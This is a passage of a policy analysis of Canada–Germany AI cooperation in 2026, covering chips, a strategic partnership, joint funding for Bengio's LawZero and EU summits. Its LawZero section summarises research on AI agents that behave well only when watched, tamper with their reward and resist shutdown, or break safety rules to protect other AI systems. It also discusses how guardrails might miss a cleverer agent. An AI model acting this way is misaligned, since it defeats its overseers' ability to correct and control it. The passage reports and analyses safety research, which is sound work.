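| Fast memory | None in quantity | None in quantity |
| Packaging | Mostly for industrial chips, plus research | IBM's plant in Bromont, Quebec |
| Optical connections | Companies and research institutes | Ranovus; the National Research Council's photonics centre |

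### Where cooperation could help

Fabrication is the largest gap, and a policy dialogue will not close it. The German government says in its microelectronics strategy, published by the Bundestag, that it wants to attract chip factories, advanced packaging and makers of materials and equipment, including for the most advanced chips. It has struggled to do so even with large subsidies. It offered Intel almost €10 billion towards two advanced factories in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled them in 2025. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden with three European partners and up to €5 billion of German state aid, but it will make chips for cars and industry with processes several generations older than those Nvidia uses.

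Photonics is a more realistic subject for joint work. The National Research Council's centre in Ottawa makes chips from materials that emit light better than silicon does, and a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin works with some of the same materials. The two could develop optical parts for data centres at a tiny fraction of the cost of a processor factory. The federal government plans to spin the centre off from the council. It promises in *AI for All* to "enhance and secure" Canada's chip design and fabrication but doesn't say how much it will spend.

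Canada and Germany could also design specialised AI chips together, for example to run trained models in factories or cars. IBM could package such chips in Bromont, though IBM is an American company. TSMC or another foreign manufacturer would still have to make the most advanced ones. A new designer would also have to persuade programmers to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

A Canadian or German design would remove Nvidia from the supply chain, but the American government could still restrict access to the chips. It claims the power to control chips made abroad with American software or equipment, and it used this power in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC.

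Raw materials are another possible, though rather distant, Canadian contribution. On 17 June, Carney and Merz welcomed a partnership between Canada's Sio Silica, Germany's RCT Solutions and others to extract silica sand in Manitoba that is more than 99.9 per cent pure, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Chipmakers need far purer silicon, so other companies would have to refine the material much further. The partners' second project in Manitoba is a solar manufacturing hub, and much of the silica may end up in solar panels.

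On the same day, the two leaders agreed to work together on stockpiling critical minerals, "leading to capital investments by the end of 2026" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). This commitment is firmer than anything in Ottawa's account of the chip declaration because it has a deadline, although it also doesn't specify an amount of money.

### The strategic partnership

Carney and Merz met again on 7 July, at the NATO summit in Ankara, and launched negotiations on a Canada–Germany Strategic Partnership Agreement. Their joint statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada and also in the German Federal Government's *Canada-Germany Joint Statement*, lists five main areas:

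- Security and defence.
- Technology, AI and space.
- Supply chains and critical minerals.
- Energy.
- Investment.

The two leaders asked their foreign ministers to negotiate the agreement and said they intended to finalise it before the end of the year. They had agreed only to negotiate a partnership, but *Stronger together* (2026), an article on deutschland.de, which is produced with Germany's foreign office, describes the partnership itself as already "agreed" in July.

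The joint statement mentions AI only in the title of one area. In his summary of the meeting, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised "concrete projects and commitments" but listed only "technology", not AI. The deutschland.de article reports that the two countries plan joint investment in AI computing capacity and want to depend less on major US technology companies. This lends some support to Heise, which reported much the same about joint investment in February. The article gives no investment figures for either country, and it presents these plans as part of the existing AI cooperation, so they may not appear in the new agreement.

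Defence matters much more to the relationship. The day before the Ankara meeting, Carney announced that Canada had chosen Germany's TKMS over a South Korean company to build its new submarines (Digital Journal, *Canada chooses Germany's TKMS to build new fleet of submarines*, 2026). Canada plans to buy up to twelve, the largest submarine order in TKMS's history. Norway developed the model with Germany, and in a joint statement Carney, Merz and Støre (2026) wrote that the three countries' commitment "extends beyond security and defence". It is unclear whether AI or other technology investment was part of the German offer. TKMS is a customer of Cohere, but there is no public evidence that the submarine contract depended on this.

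The negotiators have not said whether the partnership agreement will be legally binding. The leaders called it a "flexible strategic framework", which sounds more like another political document than a treaty. A treaty would also take longer, because it would normally go before the House of Commons and might well need the Bundestag's consent if it covered defence and security. For AI, a non-binding agreement would add little to the February declaration unless it came with a budget or named projects.

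In a telephone call on 24 August, Carney and Merz discussed closer cooperation on defence, security, energy and AI. In his summary of the call, Carney counted the AI declaration among the "agreements" the two countries had signed over the past year, although it is a statement of intent.

Neither government appears to have announced the signing of the partnership agreement by early December. In September, the foreign ministers, Anita Anand and Johann Wadephul, signed a narrower agreement in Ottawa that makes it easier to exchange classified documents. *Wadephul and Anand affirm German-Canadian cooperation* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa, gives arms cooperation and the submarines as its main uses. The agreement could also help the governments share results from testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, which they may want to keep secret.

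## September 2026: joint public money for LawZero

Canada and Germany first promised joint public money for AI on 16 September 2026, when they announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Montréal. The announcement is more clearly linked to the declaration than the Cohere merger is, because the declaration had identified this kind of research as a possible area of cooperation. The money is for an unusual kind of AI that makes predictions but does not pursue goals. LawZero hopes to use it to stop other AI systems from doing harm, but it is far from certain that this will work.

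### From a letter of intent to an announcement

On 19 February, five days after the signing in Munich, Solomon said in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. According to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026), LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from the federal government or in total. The Globe and Mail reported that month that more than $100 million was under discussion.

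Governments rarely draft and sign such a letter within five days, so Canada's support probably did not depend on the declaration. LawZero was already an obvious candidate for federal money, as a Montréal laboratory led by one of the country's best-known scientists. Solomon praised it alongside Cohere at the launch of the national AI strategy in June, but none of the strategy's main sums was for LawZero. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's managers were still seeking federal money for staff and computing in mid-July.

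Germany had less reason to pay for a Canadian nonprofit, especially as it was already funding ten European teams through SPRIND's competition for new AI models. The declaration, or the ministers' talks around it, is the most likely reason Germany contributed. The two governments took up AI safety again in Berlin that November.

### What "up to C$300 million" means

LawZero (2026) called the money "a commitment of up to $300M in joint funding" in its headline, but some coverage dropped the "up to". Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, wrote that the laboratory had "secured" the full amount. LawZero could receive much less than that, just as a team that drops out early from SPRIND's competition gets only a fraction of the maximum.

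The joint total does not show how much each country will pay, over how many years, from which budgets or on what conditions. The Globe and Mail's figure gives some indication of Canada's share, but it dates from seven months before the announcement. The number of years matters as much as the split between the countries. Over three years, the full sum would come to C$100 million a year, enough for a fairly large laboratory, while over ten years it would come to C$30 million a year.

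An announcement at a conference does not by itself give LawZero a legal claim to the money. In Canada, a department normally pays a nonprofit under a signed funding agreement, which sets out what the nonprofit may spend the money on and when the department can stop paying. Parliament must also approve the spending. In Germany, the Bundestag must approve both the yearly budget and any promise that binds the government to pay in later years. The C$300 million is therefore the most the two governments have offered, and the legally committed amount could be much lower.

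It is still a very large offer for AI safety research. In July 2025, Canada joined a British programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The programme offered grants of up to C$1.8 million and had Bengio on its advisory board (Government of Canada, 2025). The offer to LawZero could pay for more than 160 grants of the maximum size. It is six times what Canada's June strategy gives its own AI Safety Institute and around one and a half times SPRIND's €125 million competition, but less than a fifth of what Ottawa has promised Cohere.

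### The laboratory

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He began working on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024, about a year after ChatGPT convinced him that AI was advancing dangerously fast. LawZero was incorporated in May 2025 and launched in June with about US$30 million in donations. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy linked to former Google chief Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). A Gates Foundation grant in August brought the total to more than US$35 million, or about C$49 million (LawZero, 2025). The two governments are offering roughly six times that amount.

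LawZero had about 40 employees in July 2026 and worked in Mila's building in Montréal. Sam Ramadori, who runs it with Bengio and previously led a building-management startup, wanted to have 100 employees within a year and eventually well over 300. Riehl reported that the laboratory will use the new money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

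Under these plans, Germany gets an office and some research jobs, while the computers stay in Canada. Solomon said that the investment would ensure AI was built "on Canadian terms", although German taxpayers are helping to pay for the project.

The money may also affect LawZero's independence. The laboratory says it chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressure. If it receives the full C$300 million, governments will have provided about 86 per cent of its known funding. Having two government funders helps a little, since LawZero could turn to one if the other lost interest or tried to influence its findings. How much it helps depends on how they split the funding. If Canada provided nine-tenths of the public money, LawZero could not easily risk displeasing the Canadian government.

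### Why Bengio wants an AI that does not act

Most leading AI companies are building agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so that it reliably avoids harmful behaviour, and they describe several ways this can go wrong.

A developer can specify the wrong goal for an AI agent. An agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might delete patients from it, which satisfies the instruction but not its purpose. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from correct instructions. It might behave well in training because good behaviour earns approval, then behave differently once nobody is checking. Bengio and colleagues call this second problem goal misgeneralization. It is hard to detect because the agent passes the tests its developers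 give it before release.

Reward tampering is an extreme case. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A sufficiently capable agent could take control of the scoring and give itself the highest score. It would then have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since that would end the reward. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, where tampering is feasible, combining it with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximising reward.

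They see a different danger in imitation. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people lie, protect their friends and fear death. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that discusses Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system, suggests that this may explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so did nothing for the user's task.

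Developers could respond by making agents less capable, giving them narrow knowledge or limiting how far ahead they can plan. Bengio and colleagues discuss these options but mainly propose separating intelligence from agency. They call the result Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who wants only to understand the world.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

In the 2025 design, Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability.

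The training data have to distinguish between a claim and the fact that somebody made it, a form of labelling LawZero calls epistemic contextualization. An ordinary language model trained on thousands of posts saying the earth is flat learns to write similar posts. LawZero wants its data to record as true only that a person posted the claim, and to leave open whether the claim is true. The model then has to explain why people posted it. "Some people believe false things" fits the rest of the evidence far better than a flat earth, so the model should give the claim a probability close to zero, however often it appears in the data.

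The model weighs competing theories by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. Each theory starts with a prior probability, usually higher for simpler theories, and gains probability if it predicts the data well. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. There are far too many theories to list, so a neural network learns to approximate the answers the full calculation would give.

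LawZero must also prevent the model from learning to pursue goals. Reinforcement learning rewards an output for what happens after the system produces it. Scientist AI's training scores an answer only on how well it fits the evidence, regardless of its consequences. *AI Safety* calls this consequence-invariant training. It doesn't reward the model for changing the world to make its predictions come true.

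Even an honest prediction can change events, though. If a trusted AI forecasts that a candidate will lose an election, some supporters may stay home, and the candidate may lose because of the forecast. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. They would also use another copy of Scientist AI to check answers and withhold any that could influence events in unethical ways. They would not let the model keep any memory between questions, which makes it harder for a long-term plan to develop.

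Bengio and colleagues also say that Scientist AI would become safer as it gets more computing power. They argue that its training has only one best solution, the correct probabilities, and that more computing power brings the model closer to it. If they are right, this is a major advantage over current models, which become more prone to deception with more training, according to evidence they cite. But the argument depends on the training approaching that solution, and a large neural network can do very well on average while being badly wrong about the rare cases that a safety system is meant to handle.

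### A guardrail in numbers

LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that checks an AI agent's proposed actions and blocks any that are too dangerous. Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and people decide how much risk to accept.

Suppose an agent is about to install a software patch on a hospital's servers. *AI Safety* also uses a patch as an example, but the hospital and all the numbers here are made up. The guardrail requests the probability that the patch will make patient records unavailable, and Scientist AI evaluates three theories.

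| Theory about the patch | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works as described | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| It clashes with an old database | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| It contains a hidden backdoor | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.8% |

The total risk is the sum, over all theories, of the probability of the theory multiplied by the chance of harm if it is true:

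P(harm | action, evidence) = Σ P(theory | evidence) × P(harm | action, theory)

If the hospital accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the patch. The patch is very probably fine, and a system that relied only on the most likely theory would have installed it. Nearly all of the risk comes from the two less likely theories, which is why Bengio wants a system that keeps track of them.

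To gather more evidence, the hospital installs the patch on a copy of its servers, and nothing goes wrong. A good patch would pass this test 99 per cent of the time, a patch that clashes with the database 10 per cent of the time, and one with a backdoor 95 per cent of the time, because the backdoor stays hidden. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's old probability by these figures and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The probability of a clash falls to 0.4 per cent, but that of a backdoor stays at about 1 per cent. The total risk is still just under 1.1 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the patch again.

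Next, a programmer reviews the code. Such a review would find nine out of ten backdoors, and this one finds none. The probability of a backdoor therefore falls to 0.1 per cent and the total risk to about 0.3 per cent, so the guardrail lets the patch through.

A limit that looks strict for one action can be much too loose for an agent that takes thousands. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.3 per cent chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is about 95 per cent. To keep the overall risk below 1 per cent, the hospital would need a limit of about 0.001 per cent per action. The guardrail would then probably block a lot of useful work, and its estimates would have to be reliable at very low probabilities.

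Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. "Patient records become unavailable" is easy to check, but many harms are not. Bengio and colleagues write that formally separating right from wrong appears impossible without listing every case. Scientist AI can answer questions in ordinary language, which helps, but people can still forget to ask about an important harm.

### How far the research has got

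LawZero's main papers argue for the design more than they test it. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which followed in the summer of 2026, presents what it calls a formal safety argument, an attempt to derive safety from stated assumptions about how the model learns.

Its main idea is that accuracy and honesty support each other. To deceive people about a dangerous patch, a model would have to give false answers about the patch, the code, the person who wrote it and anything else a user might ask to check. Each false answer would fit the evidence less well and lower the model's training score, so training would discourage coordinated deception. This is a good argument against elaborate lies, but it applies less to a single wrong answer to a question that the training data hardly cover.

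In 2024, Bengio and several colleagues developed cautious guardrails that look for theories that are both plausible and alarming, instead of relying only on the average across theories. They tested the guardrails in a simple simulated gambling game where some choices lead to an explosion. Such a game can show that the mathematics works as intended, but it is very different from using the guardrails on an agent with access to a hospital's servers.

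A convincing test would put the guardrail in front of a strong agent on many realistic tasks, some with hidden dangers. LawZero would need to report how many harmful actions the guardrail stopped, how many harmless ones it blocked by mistake, and whether the results held when the agent tried to mislead the guardrail. It would also need to check the model's probabilities. If the model gives each of 1,000 events a 1 per cent chance, about ten should happen. This check is feasible for broken software but not for catastrophes, because there are no past cases to count.

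LawZero had not settled on a product by July 2026. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the laboratory saw several ways to use its research. It might work with companies such as Cohere to build its methods into their models, and might eventually offer a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Can it match agents?

Companies buy agents to get work done, while Scientist AI only answers questions. But Bengio and colleagues argue that much of the benefit of AI does not require agency. A scientist could ask the system which experiment would best distinguish between two theories about a disease, run the experiment and return with the results. For tasks that do need an agent, Bengio and colleagues suggest adding the guardrail to it.

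This is a strong reply for scientific research. For most other work, it means LawZero depends on other companies to build the agents and to be willing to add a check that costs money and slows their products. They may have a reason to add it, since large insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. Ramadori says LawZero would celebrate if other models became so safe that nobody needed to buy its product.

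I think the harder problem is whether the guardrail can understand what the agent is doing.

A more capable agent could find a way to cause harm that is too clever for Scientist AI to detect, and the estimated risk would then be low. The Bayesian approach offers some protection, because the theories should give different predictions about an unfamiliar action, which would raise the estimated risk. That works only if at least one theory includes the real danger. The guardrail's knowledge of the world therefore has to stay reasonably close to that of the best agents, which is expensive.

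At ALL IN, Bengio set a more ambitious goal for the technology, which he wanted to "leapfrog the frontier models" of other countries and strengthen the position of middle powers such as Canada and Germany, according to Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*. This goal suits the two governments, which want sovereignty as well as safety. But the technology could be useful as a guardrail without outperforming other countries' models, and so far there is much less evidence that it can leapfrog them than that guardrails are needed.

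### Can it stay non-agentic?

Even if Scientist AI has no goals, somebody can easily build an agent around it. A short program could list 1,000 possible actions, ask the model which is most likely to make a given person rich, and carry out that action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees cover goals that arise inside the model and do not prevent people from using it as part of an agent.

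*AI Safety* proposes to deal with this by surrounding the model with independent checks and controls on what the whole system may do. Those controls work only if whoever runs the system keeps them in place, and a thief who copied the model could leave them out. LawZero may therefore have to guard a powerful version closely. That would be hard to reconcile with its belief that AI should be a global public good, and with any German or Canadian hopes of sharing the model widely.

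Cohere's Aidan Gomez disputes the fears behind the project. At ALL IN he said it was misleading to tell the public there is, for example, a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, because nobody has calculated such figures. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. Gomez is right that such answers are guesses, but the case Bengio and colleagues make doesn't depend on an exact figure. They say caution is sensible when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. Gomez also named cyberattacks and biological weapons as real dangers, and a working guardrail would help against both.

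### Is the money enough?

A rough calculation gives an idea of what C$300 million can buy. If the governments paid all of it evenly over five years, LawZero would receive C$60 million a year. With 100 employees costing C$250,000 each, including overheads, it would spend C$25 million on staff and have C$35 million left for computing. At C$3.50 an hour for each AI chip, that would rent about 1,100 chips all year round. Deutsche Telekom's industrial data centre in Munich has around 10,000. With 300 employees at the same cost, LawZero would spend more than the whole C$60 million on staff.

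The money is probably enough to build and test a serious guardrail, particularly if LawZero starts from an existing open model instead of training one from scratch. It is very unlikely to let LawZero overtake the leading companies. The startup Ineffable Intelligence raised about five times as much in one round. LawZero could attract more donors or governments if its early tests go well, and Bengio has said he hopes many other middle powers will benefit from the work.

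### Germany at ALL IN

Two major Canadian–German announcements came on the first day of ALL IN: the money for LawZero and the final contract between Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The conference is an initiative of Scale AI, a federally funded Canadian industry group unrelated to the American company of that name, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's AI leadership takes centre stage at ALL IN 2026* (2026). A sponsored preview, BetaKit's *Global AI leaders on the agenda at ALL IN 2026*, advertised more than 7,500 participants from over 40 countries. ALL IN (2026) later reported 10,000 from 50 countries.

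Germany's role as country of the year gave both governments a public event and a deadline, which can help finish an agreement. It probably did not cause either agreement, since both had been in preparation for months. The attendance figures do not cover how many German companies came or whether they found Canadian customers, which was the purpose of the German pavilion.

Wildberger used the occasion to argue that there was a huge market for safe, open and reliable models of the kind Cohere and Aleph Alpha make. He said he could think of "billions of people" who would want them. On the eve of the conference, vandals broke windows and sprayed anti-AI graffiti at the Mila building in Montréal, where LawZero does its AI safety work. Protesters gathered outside the conference centre the next day.

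Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, reported that Solomon also graded Canada's year of AI policy at the conference and showcased the alliance with Germany. A minister's grade for his own work is not strong evidence of success, but he had more to show than in February, when the partnership had produced a signed text and no money for AI. His record on computing was weaker, as Canada's large public supercomputer was still up to five years away.

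## October and November 2026: the EU–Canada summit and the Berlin Digital Summit

At a summit in Montréal on 30 October 2026, six weeks after ALL IN, Canadian and EU leaders announced Canada's access to Europe's public supercomputers, including Germany's JUPITER. The European Union granted this access; it was not part of Canada's partnership with Germany. Solomon then went to Berlin for the German government's Digital Summit, where he and Wildberger discussed the Sovereign Technology Alliance. As far as is publicly known, the alliance still had only two members in early December.

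### The Montréal summit

Carney hosted António Costa, the president of the European Council, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They launched an "Alliance for the Future", a broad Canada–EU partnership covering trade, defence, energy and technology. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), Canada is also to become the EU's first "Associate Member". The two sides have yet to define that status and will work on it over the coming months. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, had said in September that the term mattered less than closer cooperation in key areas, as dpa reported in *Wadephul and Anand affirm German-Canadian cooperation*.

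The leaders announced more than twenty measures. Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, counted only three technological ones that had got beyond the proposal stage: a digital trade agreement, a pact between the two sides' competition authorities, and Canada's entry into the EU's supercomputer programme.

The proposals include a data cable between Canada and Europe. About 80 per cent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, according to a Centre for International Governance Innovation figure cited by McLauchlan, so a direct cable would reduce that dependence. In the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), the leaders also promised joint work on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure", data, models and software. These aims are close to what Canada and Germany want from the Sovereign Technology Alliance.

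The two sides explicitly mentioned the United States at least once, in a passage of their joint statement where they regretted American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, although Scott wrote that they had not. The passage is also somewhat relevant to access to American technology, which sanctions could cut off.

### EuroHPC

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a funding agency under EU law that pools money from the EU and participating states to buy supercomputers and pay for research on supercomputing technology, software and skills. Canada became the 39th participating state on the day of the summit, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). The network includes 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories", which help researchers and companies use the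 machines for AI.

Canada gets no fixed share of this computing time, so Canadian researchers and companies will have to apply for it in competition with applicants from the other participating states. The EU paid about half of JUPITER's cost of roughly €500 million and gets a matching share of its time, equivalent to about 12,000 of its Nvidia chips. German institutions allocate the rest. If Canadian teams won a twentieth of the EU's share, they would have the equivalent of 600 chips running all year. That would be very useful to a university group or a startup, but far too little to train a model that competes with the best.

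Neither the Canadian government nor EuroHPC appears to have published what Canada will pay or when the first Canadian projects can start. Participating states often contribute by funding their own institutions' part in joint projects, so much of the money could stay in Canada. Some EuroHPC activities depend on EU funding programmes that Canada has not joined. Canada has been associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, since 2024, but it ends in 2027 and Canada has not yet negotiated its place in the next one.

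Solomon described the benefit as "access to a compute power no one can build alone". He told McLauchlan that Canada would be open to adding its planned public supercomputer to the network. Ottawa has an $890 million programme for that machine and expects to choose a project leader in early 2027. Canada will also contribute to Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital model of the planet for predicting extreme weather and the effects of climate change.

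The German declaration probably had little to do with this. The Logic reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had already said she wanted Canada to be the first "offshore" country in EuroHPC. In December 2025, two months before Munich, she and Solomon signed a memorandum on AI that included support for access to large-scale computing, according to BABL AI's *EU and Canada Deepen Digital Partnership With New Focus on AI*. As an EU member and JUPITER's host, Germany may have supported Canada's entry, but there is no public evidence that it pushed for it.

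### Digital trade and AI rules

The digital trade agreement covers cross-border data flows, electronic contracts and invoices, consumer protection, and cooperation between regulators. A Canadian software company that sells in Germany and Spain should face fewer conflicting requirements. Canada and the EU traded almost €20 billion in digital services in 2025, according to European Commission figures that Scott cites. Negotiations have finished, but the agreement isn't in force. On the European side, agreements purely about trade usually need approval only from the EU's own institutions. If that is the case here, the agreement should avoid the long wait for national parliaments that has held up CETA.

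The plans for AI rules are less advanced. Canada and the EU want to work towards recognising each other's AI safety assessments, digital identities and cybersecurity arrangements. With mutual recognition, a Canadian laboratory could test whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, and a European authority could accept the result without repeating the test. Each side would have to trust the other's methods. Canada has no general AI law that requires such tests, so the EU might have to decide whether to accept voluntary ones.

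### What Germany can settle without the EU

Germany cannot reach its own agreement with Canada on most of these matters, because it has transferred the power to do so to the EU or shares it with the other member states.

| Matter | Who decides on the European side | What Germany could do alone with Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and digital trade | The EU | Help companies find customers |
| AI regulation | The EU, through the AI Act | Exchange advice on applying the rules |
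| Transfers of personal data | The EU sets the conditions | Very little |
| Time on JUPITER | EuroHPC for the EU's share, German institutions for the rest | Offer Canadians some of the German share |
| Research grants and investment in companies | Germany, within EU limits on state aid | Fund joint projects and buy shares |
| Government purchasing | Germany, within EU tendering rules | Buy Canadian products, but not favour them over French or Dutch ones |
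| Work visas | Mostly Germany | Speed up visas for AI specialists |
| Defence and classified information | Mostly Germany | Share test results and buy equipment together |

The two governments' main joint results on AI so far are the offer to LawZero and their stakes in Cohere. These are research grants and investments, for which Germany needs little from the EU. Germany depends heavily on the EU for rules and standards, where the two governments' promises are vaguest.

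### Solomon in Berlin

Merz spoke at the Digital Summit on 2 November. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* ("In time with the economy"), reported that Merz described an "epochal change" that was shifting power and resources on a huge scale, and called for a considered response based on values. Merz also hosted a ministerial discussion, "Shaping AI: From Sovereignty to Scale", in which Solomon took part. Solomon gave a keynote at a separate session on cooperation between "tech middle powers" and on building the Sovereign Technology Alliance.

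He and Wildberger then discussed how to build on the alliance, their support for Cohere and the money for LawZero. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, they also stressed common AI standards and AI safety. The February release had dropped the phrase "AI safety". Wildberger called the approach "sovereignty through partnership", which he said meant pooling research and business capabilities and reducing technological dependencies. The two ministers announced no new money, project or deadline.

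Solomon also met three other European officials: Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister delegate for AI and digital affairs; Willemijn Aerdts, the Dutch minister for the digital economy and sovereignty; and Viktor Rossi, Switzerland's federal chancellor, who runs the Swiss government's staff office. Ottawa did not report that Solomon had invited any of them to join the alliance.

He met with three companies: SAP; Schwarz Digits, whose parent company is Cohere's lead investor; and Giesecke+Devrient, a Munich company that makes banknotes and security technology for payments and digital identities. They discussed AI adoption and digital innovation in Canada. All three could sell to Canadian banks or public authorities, so the talks may have been as much about German exports as about joint projects. The Canadian government reported no contracts.

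German critics found the summit too friendly to business. Leisegang argued that the government had wasted a chance to discuss how society should regulate AI, talking instead about growth and data use. In *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) ("AI as social policy"), the German digital-rights organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie welcomed Merz's statement that AI is a matter of social policy. But it objected that the summit had hardly any critical or civil-society voices and that Germany's dependence on big technology companies was growing.

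The government had provided fresh evidence for that last complaint two weeks earlier, when it celebrated Nvidia and Amazon at its investment summit in Berlin. Beckedahl (2026), in *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf* ("The federal government is giving up digital sovereignty"), described €300 million for graphics chips as a gift to Nvidia and calculated that the €16 billion Amazon had promised to invest in the coming year was almost what it was already spending in Germany each year. Calling the chip money a gift is unfair if Germany gets working chips in return, but the sum is considerably more than the entire joint offer to LawZero, which is worth somewhat under €200 million.

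### An alliance of two

No third country appears to have formally joined the Sovereign Technology Alliance by early December. Norway and Finland promised in the spring to explore joining, but neither seems to have announced a decision since. The Canadian account of the Berlin meeting still refers to "their" alliance, meaning Solomon's and Wildberger's.

The two governments also do not appear to have published a charter, set up a secretariat or given the alliance a budget. In February, the Canadian government described it as a "platform for practical cooperation", which could mean little more than regular meetings between ministers. A small group can operate without a secretariat, but it is harder to do without a charter, because a government that wants to join needs to know what it would be agreeing to.

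Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on supply chains for AI and chips, has grown much faster. The United States launched it in December 2025, and about a dozen countries had joined by mid-March, according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Sweden joined when its foreign minister signed a declaration during a visit to Texas. Norway announced on 5 May that it would join too (Reuters, 2026), 75 days after Tung and Solomon had met in New Delhi, which shows that the Norwegian government could decide quickly.

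The United States has more to offer, including sought-after chips, and its invitations are hard to refuse. Reuters describes the American group, Pax Silica, as part of a strategy to reduce dependence on China, so joining it does not rule out joining the alliance. So far, Norway has joined only Pax Silica.

### The other promises

Canada and Germany have also published very little about the practical commitments they made or discussed over the previous year.

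| Promise | Public result by early December 2026 | Closest development |
|---|---|---|
| Workplan, written by "key contacts" in each ministry | None found | None |
| Joint investment in computing | No joint data centre or chip purchase | Canada's entry into EuroHPC |
| Talent exchange | No joint programme | LawZero's planned Berlin office |
| Common AI standards | No standard named | EU–Canada plans on safety assessments |

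A workplan may well exist. Officials in both countries had to coordinate the LawZero announcement, and ministries often keep such papers to themselves.

In the summer, the deutschland.de article *Stronger together* mentioned plans for joint investment in computing capacity, but neither minister announced any such investment in Berlin. The closest thing to one is the part of the LawZero money that will pay for computers in Canada. Those computers would serve one laboratory, and the governments have not said how much of the money for them comes from Germany.

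People who want to move between the two countries may benefit more from the EU. Canada and the EU are starting negotiations to expand Canada's part in Erasmus+, the EU's student and skills exchange programme. That would help students in every subject, but it would do little for a Toronto engineer who wants to spend a year at a German robotics company. Canada and Germany could fund such placements themselves, cheaply and without EU involvement.

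Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards, and Germany is one of many participants. A test method that only Canada and Germany agreed on would therefore have no special legal status in the EU. If it were good, other countries might still copy it, and Canada and Germany could propose it together in international committees. Solomon and Wildberger have not said which systems or risks they want to start with.

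A week after the Berlin summit, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, along with other countries and major developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Canada and Germany could hardly set common safety standards for the most capable models without the American companies that build them. A group that includes those companies is therefore probably more useful for safety than one designed to reduce dependence on them.

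### The UK–Germany technology deal

In October, Germany also expanded its technology partnership with Britain. The two governments announced an Industrial Tech Corridor to connect growing AI companies with large industrial customers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK and Germany target deeper tech collaboration with expanded deal*). Its backers include Allianz, Bosch, RWE and Siemens. The governments planned a first meeting of chief executives, AI companies and senior officials by the end of the year. They will also share around €20 million for joint quantum research.

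The British deal is better designed for industrial AI, where Canada and Germany seemed to complement each other best. A startup with software that predicts when machines will break down needs a factory willing to try it. The corridor starts with companies that own factories and power plants, and firms in both countries are asked to develop uses on an industrial scale. Canada and Germany have relied on trade fairs and ministers' meetings instead, and have not announced a comparable group of customers.

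The Canadian partnership has more public money. The offer to LawZero is worth about nine times the Anglo-German quantum fund, excluding Canada's investment in Cohere. But the money goes to one laboratory and one company, while the corridor is open to many firms. It is too early to compare results, since backing from Bosch or Siemens does not oblige either company to buy anything.

Wildberger said the corridor was an important step towards "strengthening our digital sovereignty", much as he had said of the agreements with Canada and India. Germany also has a partnership with Brazil. In September, the Indian, Brazilian and Canadian ambassadors were due to discuss their countries' AI partnerships with Germany on a panel in Berlin, according to AIDAQ's *Tech Middle Powers in the Global AI Race* (2026). Canada may gain access to Europe's AI market through Germany, but it is one of several partners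 for the German government.

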